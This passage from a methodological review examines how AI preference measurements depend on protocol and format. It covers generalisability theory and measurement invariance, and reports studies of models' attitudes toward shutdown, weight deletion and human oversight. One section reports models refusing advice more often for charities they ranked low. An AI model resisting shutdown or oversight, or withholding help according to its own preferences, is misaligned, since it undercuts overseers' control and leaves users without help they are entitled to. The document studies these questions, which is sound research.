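Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short choices with long written arguments. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading models.

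In the short format, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, with each action labelled with the values behind it. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, starting with those for the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then identified the arguments and labelled them with values from a list of 301. The earlier a value appeared on average, the higher it ranked.

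Results from the two formats correlated only weakly, and further training of the base model improved the match modestly. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with rankings from five. Long answers of different lengths were less consistent on survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas.

Noise probably accounts for part of this. In the short format, 1,360 choices have to determine the scores of 301 values, and each choice involves several values. A model that decides someone should disclose an illness gets credit for honesty, courage and love, even if only one of them influenced the decision. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers per dilemma with the same prompt, OLMo's rankings agreed poorly even with one another, so they can't be expected to match rankings from another format. The long format also relies on the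 models putting their preferred values first, but they may have followed the usual order of a persuasive essay instead.

### Dilemmas without consequences

A choice can still be hypothetical when a model answers in free text. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) say they compare stated and revealed preferences, but both sets of questions are hypothetical. They asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then posed specific scenarios that tested the same principles.

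GPT-4.1, for instance, agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would kill two people, it chose not to. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from its stated principle, but agreeing to sacrifice one person for five doesn't commit anyone to sacrificing two. In another case, the general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The answer is a belief about people in general, so a character in a scenario who chooses differently doesn't contradict it.

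Across all 23 questions, the probability of following a principle differed between the general and specific versions by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the specific probabilities p with the general ones q:

D = Σ p · ln(p/q).

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 on this measure and Gemini 0.424. Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. The scores can't support that conclusion, because the formula gives much more weight to changes that start near certainty. A shift from 0.50 to 0.87 scores 0.31, while an equal shift from 0.99 to 0.62 scores 1.09. GPT-4.1 may have scored higher simply because its answers to the general questions were closer to certainty.

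The comparison excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral. The model did take sides in the specific scenarios, so the format of the general questions determined whether it had a stated preference to compare.

### Letters, rooms and coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave models choices that affected what happened next. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 300 times each, and wrote letters on the most common themes. Claude Opus 4, for example, often mentioned consciousness and understanding. The model then explored a virtual building with four rooms. One room held the letters on its favourite themes, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of it. The model replied to every letter it opened.

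Each model had ten sessions without prices, ten in which the room with its favourite themes cost the most to enter, and ten in which entering the criticism room paid the most. The table shows the approximate share of letters read from the favourite-themes room. Reading equally from all four rooms would give 25%.

| Model | No prices | Favourite themes cost most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
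| Claude Opus 4 | 43% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When there were no prices, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly did what their statements suggested, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. When the models were paid to enter the criticism room, both Sonnet models read nearly half their letters there, while Opus 4 still read slightly more about its favourite themes.

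The results with prices are hard to interpret. Prices began only after a model had read four letters, but the shares cover whole sessions, so some of the apparent willingness to pay comes from free choices. The coins had no stated purpose beyond paying for entry. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. Sonnet 4 did not understand that one entry fee covered any number of letters.

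In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung had the three Claude models and an open-weight model rate their agreement with 42 statements about wellbeing, adapted from a questionnaire for people. They then made changes that should not affect the answers, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word or telling the model that it disliked cats. These changes generally altered the ratings, although some narrower patterns stayed consistent. The match between what these models said and which rooms they chose therefore doesn't extend to everything they report about themselves.

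### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* objects that a model facing a dilemma like Gu and colleagues' has no reason to think that anything depends on its answer. In the study, 20 models from ten providers had to choose between two tasks and then begin the chosen one in the same reply.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of a task that differed only in length, such as sorting 20 words or 40. They chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. A general preference for writing less can't explain it, because both kinds of task required the same amount of text.

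In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers also had another model write questions designed to elicit the kinds of text that models produce when told to write whatever they like. Almost every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of human question. Since a model wrote the leisure questions, the preference could reflect their style as well as their subjects.

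The models' preferences were broadly similar. Rankings of question types had a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. For work tasks from nine industries, the median was 0.53. The researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens without warning the models, so the models only started these tasks.

More capable models also had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues found with hypothetical outcomes. Position bias explains part of the change in cycles. The researchers put each pair in a random order, so a model that always picks the first task will produce cycles by chance. When they left out the most biased models, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles on questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. The evidence that coherence increases with capability is still good for questions, but it is thin for work tasks, where the correlation was only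 −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The models also looked more alike when they wrote than when they used a computer. Given complete freedom to write, they produced 400 essays, and a classifier labelled 84% of them "contemplative". Given free time with a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

### Advice, refusals and effort

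*AI Revealed Preferences* covers choices with consequences, but it doesn't compare them with the same models' stated preferences. Slama and colleagues' study of charitable donations connects a measured preference to later behaviour in separate conversations. The preferences it measured also changed little with the format. When the five models ranked 36 recipients in a single list, the result correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the ranking from pairwise comparisons.

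Without the prompts that discouraged refusals, all five models refused to give advice more often when a question involved recipients they ranked low. The correlations between the rankings and the number of attempts needed to get advice ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Slama and colleagues interpret this as preference affecting behaviour, but controversy around a recipient could also cause both the low ranking and the refusals.

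The link nearly disappeared when the researchers measured how well the models performed a task. They gave the models a reading test of 9,427 yes-or-no questions and told them that a user was in a competition where correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, two showed no clear pattern, and one tended to do worse for recipients it preferred. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers. The correlation between preference and accuracy was still 0.64, because a correlation measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is.

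The lack of a detectable effect on complex tasks is weaker evidence. Slama and colleagues used only 69 such tasks, which required web searches or computer security skills, and only ten recipients per model, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on the reading test. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and models that reason more might act on their preferences more.

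### Measurement error or a real difference?

Disagreement between two formats could be random error. If each format measures the same profile with some noise, the observed correlation is roughly

r_observed = r_true · √(R₁ · R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the profiles from ratings in *STONIC* had a reliability of 0.9. Random error alone would then reduce a perfect correlation to 0.43 only if the profiles from free answers had a reliability of about 0.2. If their reliability were 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.64, and some of the disagreement would be real.

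The researchers could estimate these reliabilities by splitting the situations in half and comparing the two profiles, but this would not reveal the scorer's consistent errors. If ValueLlama consistently overlooks universalism, both profiles will understate it and still match. Separating that error from a real change in the model requires a second scorer or human labels for many more answers. Until then, the low correlations between free text and other formats are weak evidence that models hold different values when they write.

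The evidence for a real difference is much better for effort. Slama and colleagues measured the models' preferences consistently in two formats, and those preferences predicted advice almost perfectly. They also measured accuracy precisely, over thousands of questions. Noise therefore can't explain why a strong preference changed the reading scores by less than a percentage point. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition also suggests a real difference.

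That difference need not be a contradiction, because doing a task well depends on skill as well as preference, and developers train models to help users regardless of who benefits. Similarly, a person who prefers one charity to another can still proofread both charities' leaflets with equal care.

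## How much of a score comes from the protocol

Comparing two formats can show that they disagree, but not how much of a model's score would stay the same under a third. Researchers can estimate this with *generalisability theory*, a statistical method from psychological testing. They test the same models on the same outcomes under several protocols, several times each, and then divide the variation in the scores among its sources.

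### Dividing up the variance

Shavelson and Webb (1981) illustrate the method in *Generalizability Theory* with a study of anxiety in 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers questioned each survivor, and two raters scored each interview. Lasting differences between survivors, which the study was meant to measure, had a variance of 1.84. But the interviewers also got different impressions of the same survivors, which added a variance of 1.82. Disagreement between the raters about particular survivors added 0.27, and the remaining 1.58 was unexplained.

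With one interviewer and one rater, lasting differences make up 1.84/(1.84 + 1.82 + 0.27 + 1.58), or 33%, of the variance that affects how survivors compare. This share is the *generalisability coefficient*. Averaging over more interviewers or raters reduces the error they introduce. By these figures, a second rater would raise the coefficient from 0.33 to 0.40, and a second interviewer would raise it to 0.48.

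In a study of values, models take the place of the survivors and protocols take the place of the interviewers. Researchers usually want a whole value profile, so they also need to separate the outcomes. Five kinds of variation then matter, shown here with shutdown as the example:

- **Outcome:** all the models are less willing to accept shutdown than free time, whatever the protocol.
- **Protocol by outcome:** all the models accept shutdown more readily, relative to other outcomes, under one protocol than under another.
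- **Model by outcome:** one model is more averse to shutdown than the other models are, whatever the protocol.
- **Model by protocol by outcome:** one model is more averse to shutdown than the others under one protocol but less averse under another.
- **Residual:** a model's score for shutdown changes when the researcher repeats the same protocol.

If a model scores shutdown 0.5 points lower than the average model does under each of two protocols, that difference belongs to the model-by-outcome component. If it scores shutdown 0.5 points lower under one protocol and 0.5 points higher under the other, its average difference is zero, and the variation belongs to the model-by-protocol-by-outcome component, which is the form the *model-by-protocol interaction* takes in a value profile.

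### Fifteen outcomes under five protocols

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this method to 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, including shutdown, deletion of its weights (the numbers that define the model), human oversight, repetitive work and memory across conversations. Earlier studies of such preferences had reached conflicting conclusions, but they differed in their outcomes and models as well as their protocols. Hung kept the outcomes and models the same and changed only the protocol:

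| Protocol | What the model does | Score | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Chooses between two described states | Fitted utility | 2,400 |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it would choose | Fitted utility | 1,200 |
| Numeric ramp | Weighs points against an outcome graded in numbers | Switch point | 3,000 |
| Verbal ramp | Weighs points against an outcome graded in words | Switch point | 2,400 |
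| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate | 2,400 |

The forced-choice prompt comes from *Utility Engineering*, the numeric ramp from Mikaelson and colleagues, and the verbal ramp from Keeling and colleagues, with some wording added. Hung wrote the other two. Eight models completed each protocol five times, giving 11,400 answers for 15 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 3,000 possible scores, or fewer than four answers per score on average.

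The calculation requires a complete set of scores, and three models had too many missing. The balanced analysis covers the other five: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Utilities, switch points and exchange rates have different units, so Hung standardised the scores for each combination of model and protocol to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes any overall difference between models or between protocols. What remains is how the scores vary across outcomes:

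| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Protocol by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model by protocol by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

These figures are estimates, because chance alone would make the models' average profiles differ a little. The method corrects for this by subtraction. Write V_MO for the model-by-outcome variance, V_MPO for the model-by-protocol-by-outcome variance, and V_e for the residual. A mean square measures how widely a set of averages varies, and with five protocols and five repeats the expected mean squares are

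MS_MO = V_e + 5·V_MPO + 25·V_MO

MS_MPO = V_e + 5·V_MPO.

V_MO is the first mean square minus the second, divided by 25. Hung's components imply mean squares of about 2.007 and 1.309, so V_MO = 0.698/25 = 0.0279.

The main result compares the two components that distinguish one model's profile from another's:

V_MPO/(V_MPO + V_MO) = 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%.

Of the model-specific signal, 87.6% depends on the protocol and 12.4% stays the same across protocols. These two components together make up only 21% of the total variance, so the 87.6% is not the share of a model's score that comes from the protocol. The rest of the variance is residual variation and patterns that the models share.

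### More protocols or more repeats

The generalisability coefficient shows how well an average over several protocols and repeats captures the lasting differences between the models' profiles. With n_P protocols and n_R repeats of each, it is

G = V_MO/(V_MO + V_MPO/n_P + V_e/(n_P · n_R)).

With five of each, this gives

0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279/0.0803 = 0.348.

With one protocol and one repeat, the formula gives 0.0279/0.5521 = 0.051. Adding repeats reduces only the last term, while adding protocols reduces the last two. The table gives coefficients for other designs. The first three columns of coefficients are Hung's, and the last comes from setting the residual term to zero.

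| Protocols | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| 20 | 0.516 | 0.681 | 0.709 | 0.740 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.850 |

Ten protocols run once each would do as well as five protocols run five times each, with less than half the data. With a single protocol, even unlimited repeats would leave the coefficient at 0.124, the 12.4% share from the previous calculation.

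The estimate of about 38 protocols comes from solving the same formula for n_P. A coefficient of 0.80 is a common standard for measurements used to decide individual cases. With five repeats, reaching it requires

n_P = [0.80/0.20] × (0.1963 + 0.3279/5)/0.0279 = 37.5.

A coefficient of 0.50 would take 9.4 protocols by the same calculation, and 0.90 would take 84.5.

A researcher who uses only one protocol can't see this problem in the data. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls it "the problem of one". With a single protocol, V_MO and V_MPO are impossible to tell apart, so both look like the model's own preference. On Hung's figures, five repeats of one typical protocol would appear to have a reliability of

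(0.0279 + 0.1963)/(0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279/5) = 0.77,

although the coefficient for generalising to other protocols is only 0.096.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial, shows the same gap in simulated data on language models grading students' writing. Repeated grades from the same prompt and model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the coefficient for generalising to other prompts and models was 0.74. Five runs of one prompt and model raised it only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

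### A model's own ranking

Hung describes 0.348 as the degree to which a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes generalises across protocols. But the formula leaves out the outcome component, which contains the preferences the models share. If every model firmly preferred free time to shutdown under every protocol, that preference would add nothing to the coefficient. The figure describes how one model's profile differs from the others', so it is relevant to claims such as "Gemini is more averse to shutdown than GPT is".

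A claim that Gemini prefers free time to shutdown needs a different coefficient. Shavelson and Webb discuss the principle that researchers can make any part of the design the thing they are measuring. If that is the outcomes within one model, the shared preferences count as signal, and protocol effects that the models share count as error:

- Signal: 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162
- Error with five protocols and five repeats: 0.3124/5 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25 = 0.1149

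The coefficient is then 0.2162/(0.2162 + 0.1149) = 0.65. With one protocol and one repeat, it is 0.21. Reaching 0.80 with five repeats would take about 11 protocols. A single protocol is still a poor guide to a model's own ranking, but Hung's statement that a single-protocol study reproduces "about a twentieth" of the variance in a profile is too pessimistic for this purpose.

The five models have similar profiles, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 when averaged over protocols and repeats. This similarity leaves little model-specific variance to detect, so the 87.6% partly reflects which models Hung compared. A set of models with more varied preferences could produce a lower share under the same five protocols.

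### The simulated baseline

The estimated protocol-dependent share could be above zero even if the protocols had no effect, because some protocols measure preferences less precisely than others. To find out by how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size, in which a single profile for each model determined its answers under all five protocols. The estimated share averaged 27.8% across the simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%.

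The observed 87.6% is about twice the highest simulated value, so differences in precision are unlikely to explain it. The comparison is weaker if the simulated models' profiles differed more than those of the real models, because the simulation would then contain more model-specific signal and understate the possible effect of noise.

The share also stayed high when Hung dropped one protocol at a time (81.3% to 93.4%) or one model at a time (78.4% to 92.5%), so no single protocol or model is responsible for the result.

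These checks reuse the same answers, however, so they don't show how much the estimates would change with new models and protocols. Shavelson and Webb report simulations in which stable estimates needed at least eight levels of each varying condition. Hung's balanced analysis has five protocols and five models. Assuming normally distributed effects, the reported components imply these rough 95% intervals:

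| Quantity | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol-dependent share | 87.6% | 73% to 99% |
| Coefficient with five protocols and five repeats | 0.348 | 0.03 to 0.58 |
| Protocols needed for 0.80 | 38 | 15 to several hundred |

The conclusion that most of the model-specific signal depends on the protocol holds across the whole interval. The figure of 38 is much less certain, because it comes from dividing by a small, imprecisely measured variance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested whether safety scores depend on the software around a model, had the same difficulty with five models. Its coefficient was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

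### Agreement within families

Hung also averaged the profiles of all eight models under each protocol and correlated the averages. Protocols that used nearly the same question agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 between forced choice and self-prediction and 0.86 between the two ramps. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numeric ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

With only 15 outcomes, a correlation has to be above about 0.51 or below about −0.51 to differ clearly from zero. The correlation of −0.29 is therefore weak evidence that the verbal ramp reverses the order found in forced choices, and the 0.01 doesn't rule out moderate agreement. Averaging over models also hides differences between them, so the 0.99 doesn't show that each model correctly predicts its own choices.

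These families complicate the estimate of 38 protocols, which assumes that each new protocol is an independent draw. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, describes *nested* designs for conditions that come in groups, such as test questions that share a reading passage. Protocols could be nested within families in the same way. Suppose 0.15 of the 0.1963 came from differences between families and the rest from differences within them. Forty protocols in four families of ten, with five repeats each, would then reach a coefficient of

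0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.15/4 + 0.0463/40 + 0.3279/200) = 0.41,

instead of the 0.81 in the table. The split is invented, but it shows why a researcher would gain little from writing dozens of slightly different forced-choice prompts.

### From human oversight to weight deletion

Hung repeated the analysis for each outcome. The second column gives the variance from lasting differences between models, and the third gives the variance from differences that change with the protocol.

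| Outcome | Between models | Model by protocol | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Engaging work | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.624 |
| Repetitive work | 0.038 | 0.157 | 0.460 |
| Free time | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.382 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Which aspect of itself to preserve | 0.028 | 0.223 | 0.286 |
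| Running as parallel instances | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.255 |
| Capability restriction | 0.018 | 0.226 | 0.234 |
| Retirement timing | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.000 |
| Compute reduction | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.000 |
| Exiting a distressing interaction | 0.000 | 0.326 | 0.000 |
| Memory across conversations | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.000 |

The differences between models in willingness to accept human oversight were much the same under all five protocols. This is a real exception to the overall result, but its size is uncertain because each row compares only five models. The rough 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.99 for oversight and from 0.14 to 0.97 for criticism. Only the top three outcomes have intervals that exclude zero. Hung concludes that a different protocol would reproduce all three, which is too strong a claim for the second and third.

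The zeros at the bottom are negative estimates that Hung set to zero. A variance can't be negative, but its estimate is a difference between two mean squares, and chance can make the subtracted one larger. Shavelson and Webb note that negative estimates are common when a condition has only about five levels. If the raw estimate was just below zero, the true coefficient could be as high as 0.88.

Models with strong preferences could still produce these zeros. If all five models were equally opposed to having their weights deleted under every protocol, the coefficient would be zero because the models wouldn't differ. It could also be zero if the models held firm views that the protocols measure differently. Weight deletion has the largest model-by-protocol variance of any outcome, at 0.683, so the models differed sharply under individual protocols, but those differences didn't carry over from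 one protocol to another.

Hung points out that three of the four zeros concern existing policies. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, which is relevant to deletion and memory, and it lets some Claude models leave distressing conversations. The study doesn't support saying that one model cares more than another about these things, but it also doesn't show that none of them cares.

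### Do thresholds and choices measure the same thing?

Generalisability theory treats protocols as interchangeable samples from a larger set that the researcher would accept. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, say that there is no right answer about which conditions to include and that researchers must justify their choice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter rule, requiring variants of a prompt to measure the same thing and keep the same answer format. Hung's five protocols break that rule because they collect choices, predictions, thresholds and rates.

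A forced choice compares two outcomes, while a ramp compares one outcome with points. Mikaelson and colleagues' ramp defines its 0-to-10 scale separately for each outcome. The level reflects duration for free time and severity for a capability restriction, and these have no common unit. If a model switches at level 3 for one outcome and level 7 for another, the switch points don't show which it dislikes more. They could therefore rank the outcomes differently from its forced choices even if its preferences were stable.

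If all the models read the scales the same way, this mismatch would appear in the protocol-by-outcome component and leave the 87.6% unchanged. But models may respond differently to rising intensity. Suppose two models equally oppose a severe restriction on their capabilities, but only one also objects to mild restrictions. They would make the same forced choice about a severe restriction but switch at different points on the ramp. The method would count that difference as dependence on the protocol, even though both models were consistent.

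One of Hung's checks suggests that the scales matter somewhat. For four outcomes, the verbal ramp varied the probability, delay, duration or number of something instead of its intensity. Removing these outcomes lowered the protocol-dependent share from 87.6% to 77.7%, the largest change in any of the 13 recalculations. Most of the dependence remained, but the protocols still differed in a basic way, by comparing outcomes either with each other or with points.

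Standardisation can also exaggerate small differences. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many models never switch within the tested range. Hung estimated switch points with the Spearman–Kärber method, which on evenly spaced levels amounts to counting the levels at which the model takes the points. A model that never switches therefore still gets a score. Suppose a model takes the points at all five levels for 14 outcomes and at four levels for the fifteenth. Standardisation then puts the fifteenth outcome 3.7 standard deviations below the mean. If the model rates that outcome as ordinary in forced choices, a trivial difference on the ramp will look like a major disagreement between protocols.

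A sign error is another possible cause of the disagreement. Hung set up every score so that a higher value meant greater willingness to accept the outcome, and predicted that all ten correlations between protocols would be positive. Two were negative, and both involved the verbal ramp, for which Hung had to write the favourable wording himself. He checked the direction of the scores before the run but could not rule out an error.

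The verbal ramp is unlikely to be completely reversed, because correcting a reversal would change its correlation with the numeric ramp from 0.86 to −0.86. An error affecting only the favourable outcomes is more plausible. In either case, the share is still at least 81.3% without the verbal ramp, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

Hung used only one deployment context, one way of describing the AI system in question, and one wording of each protocol. Brennan's problem of one applies to the study itself, because any preference specific to that context counts as a lasting difference between models. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the context reorders some outcomes, so a coefficient for generalising across both protocols and contexts would probably be lower than 0.348. To separate context-specific preferences from lasting differences, a researcher would have to run the same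 models, outcomes and protocols in at least two contexts. Repeating Hung's study in a different single context would not be enough, since each study would still mix the two.

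## Comparing models across protocols

Researchers usually compare models by giving them all the same prompt. This removes format effects that the models share, but not effects that differ between models. A gap between two models' scores can therefore reflect how they respond to the format as well as what they value.

### Shared effects and interactions

A model's score under a given protocol is the sum of five parts:

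score = overall average + model effect + protocol effect + model-by-protocol interaction + random error.

When a researcher subtracts one model's score from another's under the same protocol, the overall average and the protocol effect cancel. The interaction does not. Suppose that models P and Q get these scores for how strongly they favour privacy over truthfulness:

| | Forced choice | Rating | Average |
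|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Model Q | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

A study using forced choice would report that P cares more about privacy, and a study using ratings would report that Q does. The two models' average score falls by 0.05 from forced choice to rating, which is the shared effect and does no harm. The reversal comes from the interaction, which changes the gap between the models by

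(0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.55) = 0.20.

The models tie at 0.525 only if the two formats are weighted equally, and the combined score hides that the two formats give different results. The tie therefore doesn't show that the models are equally concerned about privacy.

Random error could also produce a reversal. If each score is the average of n independent answers between 0 and 1, the standard error of that 0.20 is at most 1/√n. With 100 answers per score, it could be as high as 0.10, so the reversal might be chance. With 400, it is at most 0.05, and chance is an unlikely explanation. More answers could confirm that the order reverses, but they would not show which order to believe.

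### Measurement invariance

Comparing scores assumes that the same score means the same thing for each respondent. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, define it formally. If ξ is the trait, X the answers and g the group a respondent belongs to, then

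F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of answers. In other words, once the level of the trait is known, the group makes no further difference to the answers.

They illustrate it with a simple model of the answer to item i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i.

Here α_i is the item's starting level, λ_i is how strongly the answer responds to the trait, and ε_i is noise. Suppose two language models have the same concern for privacy, ξ = 3, and λ is 1 for both. If α is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other, they will score 3 and 3.5, and a researcher will see a difference in values that doesn't exist. Changes in the trait would still be comparable, because a one-point rise in the trait adds one point to either score. If λ also differed, the changes would not be comparable either.

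Researchers test for invariance by estimating α and λ separately in each group and checking whether they differ. This is harder with language models than with people because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, researchers have not agreed on whether a model counts as an individual or a population, or on what a representative sample of models would be.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) warned that giving human tests to models assumes invariance, meaning that the tests measure the same thing in models as in humans. This assumption can fail. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the scale.

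Invariance can fail between two language models as well as between models and people. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume invariance between models, because developers fine-tune them on different data and to different degrees. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gives a possible example. Across 45 questionnaires, the answers of 50 models varied mainly along a single dimension, which was associated with whether an item implies an inner life and with how socially desirable it is. Two models could therefore get different anxiety scores because one is more likely to describe itself as having any feelings.

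Some evidence suggests that model rankings can be stable. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. Sühr and colleagues accept this result but argue that such rankings are stable only when all the models were trained on the same data, which is not true of language models from rival developers. The recreated tests also kept the original format, so they don't show that a ranking would stay the same under a different protocol.

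### Rankings that reverse with the wording of the items

The clearest evidence of reversals comes from personality tests. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Some items are *forward-keyed*, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things"), and others are *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreement indicates less ("I keep my cool").

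Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ a model's trait and b its bias towards the high end of the scale, whatever the item says. The average answers are then

forward items: θ + b

reverse items: 2m − θ + b.

The trait score is m plus half the difference between the two averages, and the bias is half their sum minus m. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse items of a five-point scale. Its trait score is 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 and its bias is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. The model would have scored 4.2 on a test with only forward items, and 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 on a test with only reverse items, scored in the usual way.

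A bias that all models shared would cancel in a comparison. The models' biases, however, differed in size and in direction, with some favouring the high end of the scale and others the low end:

| | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between average answers to forward and reverse items | 0.61 to 0.81 | −0.82 to −0.69 |
| Share of variation between respondents due to bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

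People who agree with the forward items tend to disagree with the reverse items, as they should, but models that agree with one set tend to agree with the other. The reverse items are scored so that a high number always means more of the trait, which changes the sign of each correlation. The models that look most anxious on the forward items therefore tend to look least anxious on the reverse items. For anxiety and related traits, the correlation between the two sets of model scores is −0.68.

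A test can have high internal consistency and still have this problem. Meyer and colleagues also examined 24 measures of risk-taking, including tasks in which models chose between gambles. Across all 29 measures, answers were most consistent when nearly all the items were keyed in the same direction (the correlation between consistency and the share of reverse-keyed items was −0.95). Bias makes answers to one-sided tests agree with each other, so a researcher would find excellent reliability on the tests whose scores are least informative about the trait.

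The share of variation due to bias, 81–90%, depends partly on which models are in the sample, because bias accounts for more of the variation when the models' traits are similar. About half of the open-weight models have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and five open-weight models gave the same answer to every item. Without those five, the correlations imply a share of about 78–87%. On average, the ten proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open-weight ones, but still more than twice as much as the average person. The study covers personality and risk rather than values, but a value questionnaire with few reverse-keyed items has the same weakness.

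### Conclusions that depend on the format

An interaction can also change a general claim about models. Besides measuring how well each model's stated values matched its choices, Mahajan and colleagues asked whether the match was better in more capable models. They had capability scores for 16 of their 24 models, from an index that combines results on many benchmarks. The expanded format is the one that allows "equal" and "depends":

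| Stated format | Revealed format | Rank correlation with capability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| Expanded | Forced | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Expanded | Expanded | −0.04 | 0.88 |

A team that had used only the second pair of formats could have reported that more capable models act more in line with their stated values, but the other two pairs showed no relationship between capability and this consistency.

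Sixteen models are too few to show that the relationship changes. The correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which overlaps with the interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.3 for the correlation of −0.20. The positive correlation also falls to 0.42 (p = 0.11) when calculated from the scores rather than their ranks. A more direct test would calculate how much each model's match improves when the stated format changes, then check whether the improvement is larger in more capable models.

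Model rankings also changed in the free-text tests by Trhlik and colleagues, which covered nine models in five contexts. No ranking on any emotion or personality trait stayed the same in every context. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.2 for five unrelated rankings. The mean was 0.66. For five contexts, the average rank correlation between two of them is

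(5 × 0.66 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.58,

so a model typically moves by about 2.4 places out of nine from one context to another, although the scores behind the ranks differ very little.

Models also differ in how much context affects them. In the same researchers' comparisons of outcomes such as saved lives and sums of money, changing the context significantly moved an outcome's rank in 33% of tests for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. A change of context could therefore alter a comparison of these two models mainly by changing Claude's answers.

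### Refusals and unusable answers

A model that refuses some questions gets a score based on the rest. If models refuse different questions, their scores no longer describe the same test. Hung classified every reply in the study of 15 outcomes under five protocols:

| Model | Usable | Refused | Malformed | Cut off at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
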